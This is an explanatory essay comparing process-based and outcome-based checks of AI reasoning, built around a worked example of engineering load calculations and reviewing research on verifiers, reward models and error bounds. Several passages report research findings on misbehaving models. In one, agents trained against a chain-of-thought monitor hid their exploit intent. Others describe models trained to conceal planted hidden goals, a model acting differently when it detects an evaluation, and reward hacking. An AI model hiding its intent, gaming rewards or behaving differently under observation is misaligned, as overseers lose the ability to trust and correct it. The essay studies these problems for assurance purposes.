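# Process-based and outcome-based evaluation of AI reasoning, and the assurance each can provide

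## The task: vouching for AI reasoning when the answers are unknown

Outcome-based evaluation of an AI system's reasoning checks the final answer, while process-based evaluation checks the steps that led to it. Language models now write out long chains of steps before they answer, so an evaluator can often do either. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same distinction for training, where outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result and process supervision gives feedback on each step.

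The choice between process-based and outcome-based evaluation matters most when nobody knows the right answers. An evaluator with an answer key can count a model's mistakes. Engineering designs, long-range forecasts and new research usually have no answer key, but somebody still has to vouch for them.

### Load calculations without an answer key

Suppose an engineering firm uses a language model to write load calculations. For each beam in a building, the model works out in 100 written steps how much the beam must carry and how large it has to be. The firm has 1,000 of these calculations. A check accepts most of them, and an overseer must say how many of the accepted ones may be wrong.

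The overseer lacks *ground truth*, which is the correct answer or verdict, known independently of the AI and its checkers. A physical load test on a finished beam would supply some. A second language model's answer would not count because, as *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) explains, the second model is external to the first but not independent of it, since the two share the mechanism that generates their errors. For example, if both misread the same table in the building code, they will agree on the wrong beam.

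The 100 steps are the *reasoning trace*, which is what the model writes on the way to its answer. An *outcome check* tests only the final answer, such as whether the beam size is plausible for the span. A *process check* tests the steps, such as whether step 12 took the right snow load from the table or step 57 added the right figures. The two checks can give different results. If the model mistakenly doubles a load at step 20 and mistakenly halves it at step 60, it still reaches the right size. Each of those mistakes is a *trace error*, a wrong step in a trace whose final answer is correct.

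Small mistakes and unverified assumptions can also accumulate into an invalid result even when each step seems reasonable in isolation, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Longer calculations are more likely to contain an error, even when each step is very reliable. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of 100-step calculations contain no wrong step. An overseer who is told that a system is "99% accurate" therefore needs to ask whether the figure refers to steps or whole calculations.

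A *verifier* is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, a step or a trace. Its *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong items that it accepts, and its *false-reject rate* is the share of correct items that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects such measurements and reports that a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had a false-accept rate of 33.6% and a false-reject rate of 16.2%. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, had a lower false-accept rate of 2.0% but a higher false-reject rate of 39.2%.

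Neither rate is yet an answer to the overseer's question, which also depends on how many calculations were wrong to begin with. Write *w* for that share, *a* for the false-accept rate and *r* for the false-reject rate. The share of wrong calculations among the accepted ones is then

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

Here is what the formula gives for 1,000 load calculations, if the rates from mathematics problems carried over to beams:

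| Wrong calculations among the 1,000 | Wrong among those the language model accepts | Wrong among those AceMath-7B-RM accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 of 788 (4.3%) | 2 of 549 (0.4%) |
| 200 | 67 of 738 (9.1%) | 4 of 490 (0.8%) |
| 500 | 168 of 587 (28.6%) | 10 of 314 (3.2%) |

The same verifier can leave the firm with 4% bad beams or with 29%, and the overseer does not know which row applies. The stricter verifier does much better but rejects many correct calculations, 314 of them in the middle row. Its 2.0% is also somewhat doubtful, because it was measured on synthetic errors, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

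### Soundness and completeness

A guarantee would serve the overseer better than a measured rate. A check is *sound* if it accepts false claims only with a known, small probability, and *complete* if it accepts true claims with high probability. Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definitions to AI models. Let *F\*(x)* be the correct answer to question *x*. A verifier is complete if some honest prover can get it to accept *F\*(x)* with probability 1, for every *x*. It is sound with error *s* if it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, including one designed with full knowledge of how the verifier works.

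A sound verifier rejects every wrong item, whereas a false-accept rate is only an average over some sample of wrong items. A verifier could catch 98% of the wrong calculations in a test set and still pass every calculation that leaves out the wind load, because few in the test set did. Usage in the literature is looser. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) measures soundness by counting false positives and completeness by counting false negatives. These counts are useful estimates of the average, but they don't bound the worst case.

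Repeated questioning can limit the risk of accepting a false claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026) calculates that if a false claim survives one round of questioning with probability at most *q*, it survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q<sup>T</sup>*. With *q* at one half, ten rounds bring the risk below one in a thousand. This works only if *q* is less than 1, so that each round has some real chance of exposing the error. A verifier that does not understand wind loads can ask about them ten times and learn nothing. In the paper's experiments, which used language models as verifiers, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, leaving the verdicts close to chance.

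Requiring soundness can also lead to many correct traces being rejected. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies an algorithm that must learn, one trace after another, which verifier in a finite class *H* is the right one. If it may err in both directions, it can limit its mistakes to the order of log |*H*|. If it must never accept a wrong trace, some classes force it to make at least |*H*| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct traces. For a class of 1,000 candidates, that is roughly ten mistakes against 999. This is a worst case, and some classes lead to far fewer mistakes, but a firm that insists on never passing a bad calculation should expect to redo many good ones.

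### Grading finished work and training a model

People use checks to evaluate existing work and to train models. In evaluation, the model has already written its 1,000 calculations, and the verifier can't change them. Training uses the verifier's judgments as a signal, which makes the model more likely to write whatever the verifier accepts.

A mistake in the verifier has very different effects in grading and in training. In grading, the verifier that never notices a missing wind load passes the handful of calculations with this fault. In training, it rewards them, and since leaving out the wind load makes a calculation shorter and easier, the model can come to leave it out more often. The false-accept rate measured before training then no longer describes the verifier's performance on the model's new work.

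*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper on using one model to read another's chain of thought (its reasoning trace), provides direct evidence for this. The monitor was effective at detecting exploits, cases where an agent earned its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A small amount of training against the monitor improved the agents. After too much, they still exploited their tasks at a significant rate, but their written reasoning hid the intent. An overseer who inherits a check should therefore find out whether anyone has trained the model against it.

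### Three claims that a check might support

When a calculation passes a check, the overseer might want to conclude that the answer is right, that the system is right at a given rate, or that the system is not pursuing a goal it has not stated. Each claim needs different evidence, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may need to establish more than one claim.

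Amit and colleagues give the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, which is evidence of its overall accuracy but doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. To get assurance about that answer, Bob needs a verifier with a soundness bound, meaning that if 42 were wrong, the verifier would reject it with probability at least 1 − *s*.

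The usual evidence for a claim about the rate is a sample of the same kind of work with ground truth. The firm could have engineers redo 50 of the 1,000 calculations by hand. A sound verifier can also support such a claim, without an answer key. Amit and colleagues prove that if a verifier with soundness error *s* accepts a share *β* of a model's answers, then at least *β* − *s* of the answers are correct. If the verifier accepts 95% of the calculations and *s* is 1%, at least 94% are correct. This guarantee depends entirely on showing that the verifier is sound, and nobody has proved that for a language model reading load calculations.

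The claim about unstated aims can be false even if every answer is right. Two steel sections often both satisfy the building code, so a model could choose one supplier's section every time and all 1,000 calculations would pass any check of their correctness. More tests of the same sort would not establish whether the claim is true. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that if a model can detect signs of being evaluated, good behaviour in a finite set of tests is consistent with several different hypotheses about what the model is aligned to. In the paper's small working example, a version of Llama-3.2-3B complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when the signal was only implicit. Tests still put bounds on a model's behaviour within the conditions they cover.

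*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how well auditors can find a hidden aim when they look for one. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses per run. Using ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which uses another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator had advantages that the firm's overseer would lack, because there was always something to find and one good guess in ten counted as success.

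Assurance also depends on what the overseer can access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an exercise in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, relying heavily on samples of the training data, while the team without that data failed. An overseer who has only answers and traces is in the same position as the team that failed.

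### Where the distinction comes from

The contrast between process and outcome is old in machine learning practice, but in 2022 Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, turned it into an argument about safety. Ought placed AI systems on a spectrum from process-based systems, which are built from steps that people can understand and supervise directly, to outcome-based systems, which are optimised end to end on the final result. It pointed out that people already trust many things because of the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, even though they had not seen a series of similar telescopes deploy.

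Ought gave two reasons for preferring process-based evaluation. The first is that outcomes of long-range tasks arrive too late to use. People who need a forecast of a vaccine's effects over decades cannot wait decades to check it, and a firm cannot wait fifty years to see which beams hold. The second is that outcome measures get gamed. Any measure that people can write down only partly separates things that are good from things that seem good, and a capable enough system under pressure to score well will exploit the difference.

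The proposal depends on splitting a long task into short parts that each make sense alone, which Ought calls factored cognition. Load calculations suit this better than most work. Anyone with the table can judge whether step 12 read it correctly, but judging a step that treats two beams as sharing a load requires looking at the whole building. Someone also has to split the task, and Ought suggested that the AI system could do it, since decomposition is just another subtask. Yin documents a failure of this approach in which the model being checked gave the wrong subproblems to a verifier that got all 42 of its unit cases right.

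Ought conceded that on any one metric "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", and that such training erodes the meaning of a system's components. Its example is MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training optimised all the components together for reward, that component need not represent anything a person could interpret. In both computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced earlier structured ones, a history Ought called "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Ought hoped that a process-based system might prevent this by rejecting changes that made any component's role less clear. A reader of Ought's post asked why the people maintaining such a system would add that rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. Later developments have supported the reader's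 doubt, as training on the verdicts of automatic verifiers, which Amit and colleagues class as outcome supervision, has spread across many fields. This weakens Ought's hopes for how developers would train models, but not its point that some tasks have no outcomes to check.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, doubts that "process" is the right word. An AI that alternates between thinking and printing a step seems to be showing its process, but each printed step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody saw. The proposal therefore mixes "a plan and a hope": the plan is to audit the printouts, and the hope is that nothing else important is going on. Byrnes was assessing the writer Holden Karnofsky's version, in which the AI is sealed off while it thinks and auditors judge a small random sample of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out. He grants that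 this would avoid rewarding an AI for harmful actions that its supervisors failed to notice, but it would not stop the AI from acquiring goals that merely coincide with good audit results during training and diverge from them later. His stronger objection is that auditors would struggle to judge the steps. If an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier about its tempering temperature, an auditor who has not followed the project cannot tell whether the idea is excellent or pointless, and an AI that cares only about the audit has no reason to prefer the excellent idea. To judge well, the auditor would have to redo much of the project. Byrnes limits his argument to the kind of AI he expects, one that learns by planning and reinforcement somewhat as a brain does, and says it may not hold for language models. His point about printed steps still applies to the beams, because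 a verifier that passes step 57 has checked what the model wrote there but has not seen the computation that produced it.

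## Checking answers, and what checking steps adds

A record of correct answers is the simplest evidence about a model's reasoning, and it gives an upper limit on how often the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the firm's engineers pick 300 load calculations at random, redo them by hand and find every answer correct. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed a few wrong calculations.

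Let *p* be the true share of wrong answers. A randomly chosen answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent ones are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which a clean audit would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%. If the model's real error rate were above 1%, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find no errors. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how reliable the model seemed beforehand.

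Tight bounds require many checks. If the engineers redo 50 calculations and find no errors, the error rate could still be 6%, or 60 bad beams in 1,000. If they find one error in *n* calculations, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 calculations checked without finding an error, three times as many as the firm has. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 calculations are correct, the engineers would have to redo 950 of them, since a single bad calculation has a 5% chance of being among the 50 they skip.

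The derivation also assumes that the engineers notice every wrong answer. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so it doubles if they miss half the errors. Even expert graders make mistakes. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with Mathematical Olympiad backgrounds graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which the researchers estimate that each judge errs on about 5% of proofs. Answer keys contain mistakes too. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective. A model that repeats a mistake in the key will look correct, and a larger audit with the same key won't reveal the mistake.

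### Auditing only the easy cases

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of case that the engineers sampled. Often they cannot sample every kind, because only the easy problems have answers that anyone can check. Suppose published tables give the right size for 800 of the firm's beams, each of which simply rests on two supports. The other 200 share loads with their neighbours, and no table covers them. A clean audit of 300 simple beams bounds the error rate among simple beams at 1%. It provides no evidence about the other 200, which might all be wrong. If a share *h* of the work lies outside the audit, the bound for the work as a whole is

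(1 − *h*) × 3/*n* + *h*,

which here is 20.8%. However many simple beams the engineers audit, they can never bring it below 20%.

Error rates can rise steeply from one kind of problem to another, even within school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on grade-school word problems, where it got 17.8% of the final answers wrong. The same model got 64.6% wrong on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems.

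The reasoning behind correct answers also gets worse on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematical training find the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two collections of Olympiad-level problems. These rates are out of date because today's models are much stronger, but the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study, which an audit of only the grade-school problems would not have shown.

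### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer check accepts all those flawed solutions. This may be harmless if the firm only wants the beam size, but it matters if a contractor uses an intermediate figure, such as the load at step 57, to design the connection to a column. It also matters if mistakes that happened to cancel out in one beam do not cancel out in the next.

In one problem from Uesato and colleagues' data, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and reached the right answer, 12.

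Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this happens more often when training rewards only the answer. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the most outcome-based version, the model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each training problem, and then trained on those that reached the right answer. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the most process-based version, the model learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions.

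Some versions added a *reward model*, a second model that scores solutions. An *outcome reward model* is trained on labels for final answers only, while a *process reward model* is trained on labels for individual steps. In this case, people labeled the steps. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one by majority vote or by the reward model's scores. To measure trace error, people checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system for wrong steps.

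| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range between raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
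| Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

Without a reward model, the two kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer error, 23.5% against 22.3%. The outcome-based version used one to four tokens (word fragments) of supervision per question, while imitation used hundreds. Trace error differed much more. Uesato and colleagues report a best result of 12.4% for reinforcement learning on final answers alone, against 3.8% for their best process-based method.

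That comparison is weaker than it looks because the ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. The low end of each range counts only the errors that both raters found, and the high end counts those that either found, so the overlap means the raters disagreed about as much as the methods did. The sixth row also complicates the comparison, since a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7%. Learning from good steps at some point seems to matter a lot, perhaps more than whether the later reward was based on steps.

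The outcome reward models were trained only on labels for whether a solution reached the right answer, yet their scores agreed with that kind of label only 77% of the time and with people's step labels 85% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the final answer in order to compare. The trace errors fit this explanation. Selecting with an outcome reward model cut the imitating model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Every solution in that measurement had a correct answer, so the reward model's scores must have depended partly on the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

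*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses a similar effect. Its method, TIPS, has a language model think about a solution, label each step and then predict whether the outcome is right. Training rewards only the final prediction, but the step labels improve too. The argument assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome and that the model needs its written thinking to predict the outcome. The first assumption fails for a beam with two mistakes that cancel.

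Attention to steps also helped Uesato and colleagues' systems decide when not to answer. The imitating model got 14.1% of its final answers wrong when a process reward model selected its solutions. When it could withhold the 30% of answers that the reward model scored lowest, the error rate among the rest fell about fivefold, to 2.7%, compared with a threefold reduction for the model trained only on final answers. A firm could similarly send its lowest-scoring calculations to an engineer.

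### Choosing answers by their steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. People marked steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step, which produced about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a process reward model, based on GPT-4, to predict these labels. To score a whole solution, they multiplied together the model's estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

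*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested its reward models by *best-of-N selection*. A separate model writes *N* solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the process reward model's choices were right 78.2% of the time. It beat the outcome reward model at every *N*, and the gap widened as *N* grew. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exam questions, which the models could not have seen in training, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

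Lightman and colleagues point out that these results alone don't show that step labels caused the difference, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger, while the process reward model's set consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly. Some outcome labels were also wrong, because automatic grading marks a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is bad.

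To separate these factors, they ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. One group was trained on the large model's labels for each step, another on its judgement of the whole solution, and a third on an automatic check of the answer. The models trained on step labels performed best at every amount of data. Those trained on whole-solution judgements came second, clearly ahead of those trained on answer checks, which suggests that false positives in answer checking explain some of the disadvantage of outcome supervision but not all of it. The experiment also offers a way to reconcile the two studies. A small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues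 had made.

These results have two limitations for the overseer. Lightman and colleagues measured success by final answers, so they showed that attention to steps helps find right answers, not that the chosen solutions had valid steps. Their labellers also knew the correct final answer to each problem. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators full reference solutions, because even doctoral-level mathematicians hesitated without them. Engineers judging the firm's shared-load beams would have neither a known answer nor a reference solution. OpenAI said at the time that it did not know how far the results would generalise beyond mathematics.

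Using step scores as a reward in training can also improve answers while making the reasoning worse. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained two versions of a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. They rewarded one for the share of its steps whose results matched the reference solution, and the other for its final answer. The step-rewarded version answered 63.7% of test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-rewarded version. But on 45 problems examined more closely, only 22% of its traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded version. It tended to write long chains that contradicted themselves. Putting 90% of the reward's weight on steps and 10% on the answer raised the share of well-formed traces to 60%, with 61.1% of answers correct. The sample is small, but the result illustrates that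 a model's steps can match the expected numbers without forming a coherent argument.

### The statistical cost of learning from outcomes

Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to the problem of *credit assignment*, which is that a wrong final answer does not show which step went wrong, so the learner has to work it out. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, this disadvantage is smaller than it seems.

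They treat reasoning as a sequence of *H* steps. At each step the model is in some state *s*, takes an action *a* and earns a true reward *r\**(*s*, *a*), which the learner never sees. The learner sees *n* finished sequences, each with an outcome label equal to the sum of its step rewards. From a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, it picks the function whose step rewards add up most closely to the labels. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, this function predicts the average total reward of any new policy (a rule for choosing actions) with an error of at most about

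*H*<sup>3/2</sup> √(*C* log(|𝓡|/*δ*) / *n*).

*C* measures how well the old data cover the new policy. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of the new policy's probability of reaching that state and taking that action to the old policy's probability of doing so. Learning from step labels would require this kind of coverage too. Learning from outcome labels therefore takes at most some power of *H* times as much data, whereas earlier analyses suggested that the gap might grow exponentially with *H*.

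This is surprising because errors in the learned rewards could cancel. The learner might give step 20 too much credit and step 60 too little, and still predict the total perfectly. The proof relies on many sequences passing through the same state. When different beginnings lead into a state and different endings lead out of it, an error in one beginning may cancel an error in one ending, but it will produce a wrong total when that beginning is followed by other endings, so enough data will expose it.

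Written reasoning does not fit this picture well. When a language model writes token by token, its state is usually everything it has written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that *C* then essentially becomes the corresponding factor for whole traces, which can be enormous. If a new model is 10% more likely than the old one to write each step of a particular 100-step trace, it is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or nearly 14,000, times as likely to write the whole trace.

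The assumption that the label is the sum of the step rewards is also a problem. If a 100-step load calculation earns one point for each correct step, a calculation with two cancelling mistakes should get 98 points, but an answer check would give it full marks. Putting all the reward on the final answer would satisfy the assumption, and the theorem would then apply, but the recovered rewards would not show whether the steps were valid.

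The theorem is also limited to learning from a fixed set of data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data by trial and error. Their algorithm learns efficiently from outcomes in many settings, but they also construct a two-step problem, with rewards that depend on *d* features, where learning from outcome labels takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*. With step labels, known algorithms need only on the order of *d*<sup>2</sup>/*ε*<sup>2</sup> attempts to come within *ε* of the best policy.

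These results all bound how much data it takes to learn a policy whose reward is high on average, whereas the overseer needs to know how often a check accepts something wrong. Even if every assumption held, the firm could train an excellent model on final answers alone and still have no evidence about any particular beam.

Jia and colleagues also analyse a common way to produce step labels without human labellers. A model finishes the solution many times from each step, and the share of attempts that succeed is used to estimate the step's quality. They prove that a step's *advantage*, the amount it changes the expected success, is a valid reward for training, while the expected success itself can lead to a bad policy. Both quantities measure how useful a step is for reaching the answer, so a false step scores almost no lower on either if the model nearly always recovers from it.

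### Checking proofs that have no final answer

A theorem has no final answer to compare with a key, so training a model to write proofs requires judging the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, including some with obvious logical flaws. They therefore had to train a better verifier before they could train a model to write proofs.

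Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs written by language models. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then predict its score. It received more reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

This reward had the same weakness as an answer check, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing an error that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the problems the verifier lists exist and justify its score. When they added this judgment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, these quality marks are weaker evidence than marks from experts would be, because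 the meta-verifier awarded them and the verifier had trained on its judgments.

The researchers then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and rewarded that model partly for assessing its own proofs honestly. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human labels for new proofs with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each proof many times, the meta-verifier checked any problems it reported, and they counted a proof as correct if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but don't give a rate of agreement.

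For the hardest competition problems, the system wrote 64 proofs, checked each of them 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the results. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

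These grades are strong evidence of ability, but they only loosely bound the verifier's error rate. The proofs for all 20 fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the system "typically" identified the real flaws in its own proofs. If no flawed proof passed all 64 checks, then all 20 accepted proofs were correct, which is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14% among accepted proofs. Even this bound would hold only for similar competition problems.

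### How often the answer and the reasoning diverge

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini found the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and acceptable steps. Dekoninck and colleagues found smaller gaps. When they required a valid proof as well as a right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Two models with similar scores on an answer benchmark could therefore differ a lot in how often they give valid proofs.

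More recent models still make errors in their reasoning traces, though most do not affect the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They used only questions that required several steps of reasoning, and corrected or dropped defective ones. Of 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model repaired the mistake or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the false claim was a side remark, and in another seven, the answer did not depend on the exact value of the figure that was wrong. Only two, or 1.3% of the right answers, rested on an argument that failed.

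In one of those two, the question was how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct. Checking only the final beam size can miss an error in the same way, because a load that is 5% too low will often lead to the same steel section as the correct load.

The figure of 24 is uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues combined labels from physicists with labels from language models, and the two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79.3% of the time. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 labels. An overseer who is given a trace-error rate should ask how strict the definition of an error was and who applied it.

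A right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning when bad reasoning could easily have reached it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared mathematics with preference judgments, in which a model reads two responses to a request, writes a critique and picks the better one. On MATH-500, they almost never saw a right answer with invalid reasoning. In preference judgments, flawed critiques accompanied 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those made by a small model built for such judgments. Some of these flawed critiques were false, and others picked on trivial points and missed the main fault.

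Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of possible answers. A mathematics problem has many, so bad reasoning rarely lands on the right one, but a choice between two responses will be right half the time by luck. A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose that a share *q* of traces reason soundly and always reach the right answer, and that the rest reach it with probability *g*. The share of right answers that come from unsound reasoning is then

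(1 − *q*)*g* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*g*).

Suppose 60% of traces are sound. If there are only two options, *g*, the chance that bad reasoning finds the right answer, is one half, and 25% of right answers come from unsound reasoning. If *g* is one in a hundred, the share is 0.7%. Load calculations are mathematical, but their final answers come from a short catalogue of steel sections. If only five sections are plausible for a given span and bad reasoning picks among them at random, *g* is one fifth and the share is about 12%. The firm could reduce this by checking a more detailed outcome, such as the exact load on each support.

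A model can reach the right answer after a faulty step by luck, but also because it already knew the answer or corrected itself along the way. *GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text and looks for steps that do not follow from it. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In some, the model had used facts remembered from training that happened to agree with the text. In others, it made a mistake and then partly recognised it. A firm's model that had memorised typical beam sizes could give good answers for ordinary buildings from memory, but have no reliable calculation for an unusual one.

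These results also explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no flawed reasoning behind right answers in mathematics, while Zheng and colleagues found so much. MATH-500 is now fairly easy for strong models, which seldom need luck or a shortcut to solve its problems. Zheng and colleagues' highest figures came from weaker models on Olympiad problems. The finding that flawed reasoning rarely lies behind right answers in mathematics therefore applies to problems the model can mostly solve, and an overseer shouldn't extend it to problems at the limit of the model's ability.

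### When checking answers is enough

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome-based feedback when "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and process-based feedback otherwise. The same rule works for assurance. If a quick test can show whether an answer is right and nobody will use the steps, the reasoning behind the answer doesn't matter. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however the model found them.

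Without such a test for every answer, an audit of a random sample can be enough if the overseer needs only an error rate and the audit can establish one low enough for the purpose. The sample has to come from the work people will rely on and from the same version of the model. The firm can meet these conditions for the 800 simple beams. A 1% bound still allows eight wrong beams, and whether that is acceptable is a separate question.

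Even an incomplete answer check is useful, because a wrong answer is much stronger evidence of flawed reasoning than a right answer is of sound reasoning. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, and Zheng and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong final answer but no wrong step. If the model proposes a beam far too small for its span, the firm can reject the calculation without reading it. But the calculation may still be wrong when the size looks plausible, and a verifier given the expected answer may overlook flawed reasoning that leads to it.

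For the 200 beams that share loads, the firm has no quick test and no answer key to audit against. It could pay engineers to work out a random sample from scratch, and if 60 sampled answers all proved correct, that would put an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate. To check any particular beam outside the sample, the firm has to examine the steps.

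## Checking steps: when valid steps guarantee a valid conclusion

A step is *valid* if its result must be true whenever the things it relies on are true. Suppose the premises of a load calculation are true and all 100 steps are valid. Step 1 relies only on the premises, so its result is true. Step 2 relies only on the premises and step 1, so its result is also true. The same reasoning applies to each later step, up to step 100, which gives the beam size. An overseer who has established that the premises are true and the steps are valid can therefore know that the beam size is correct without an answer key.

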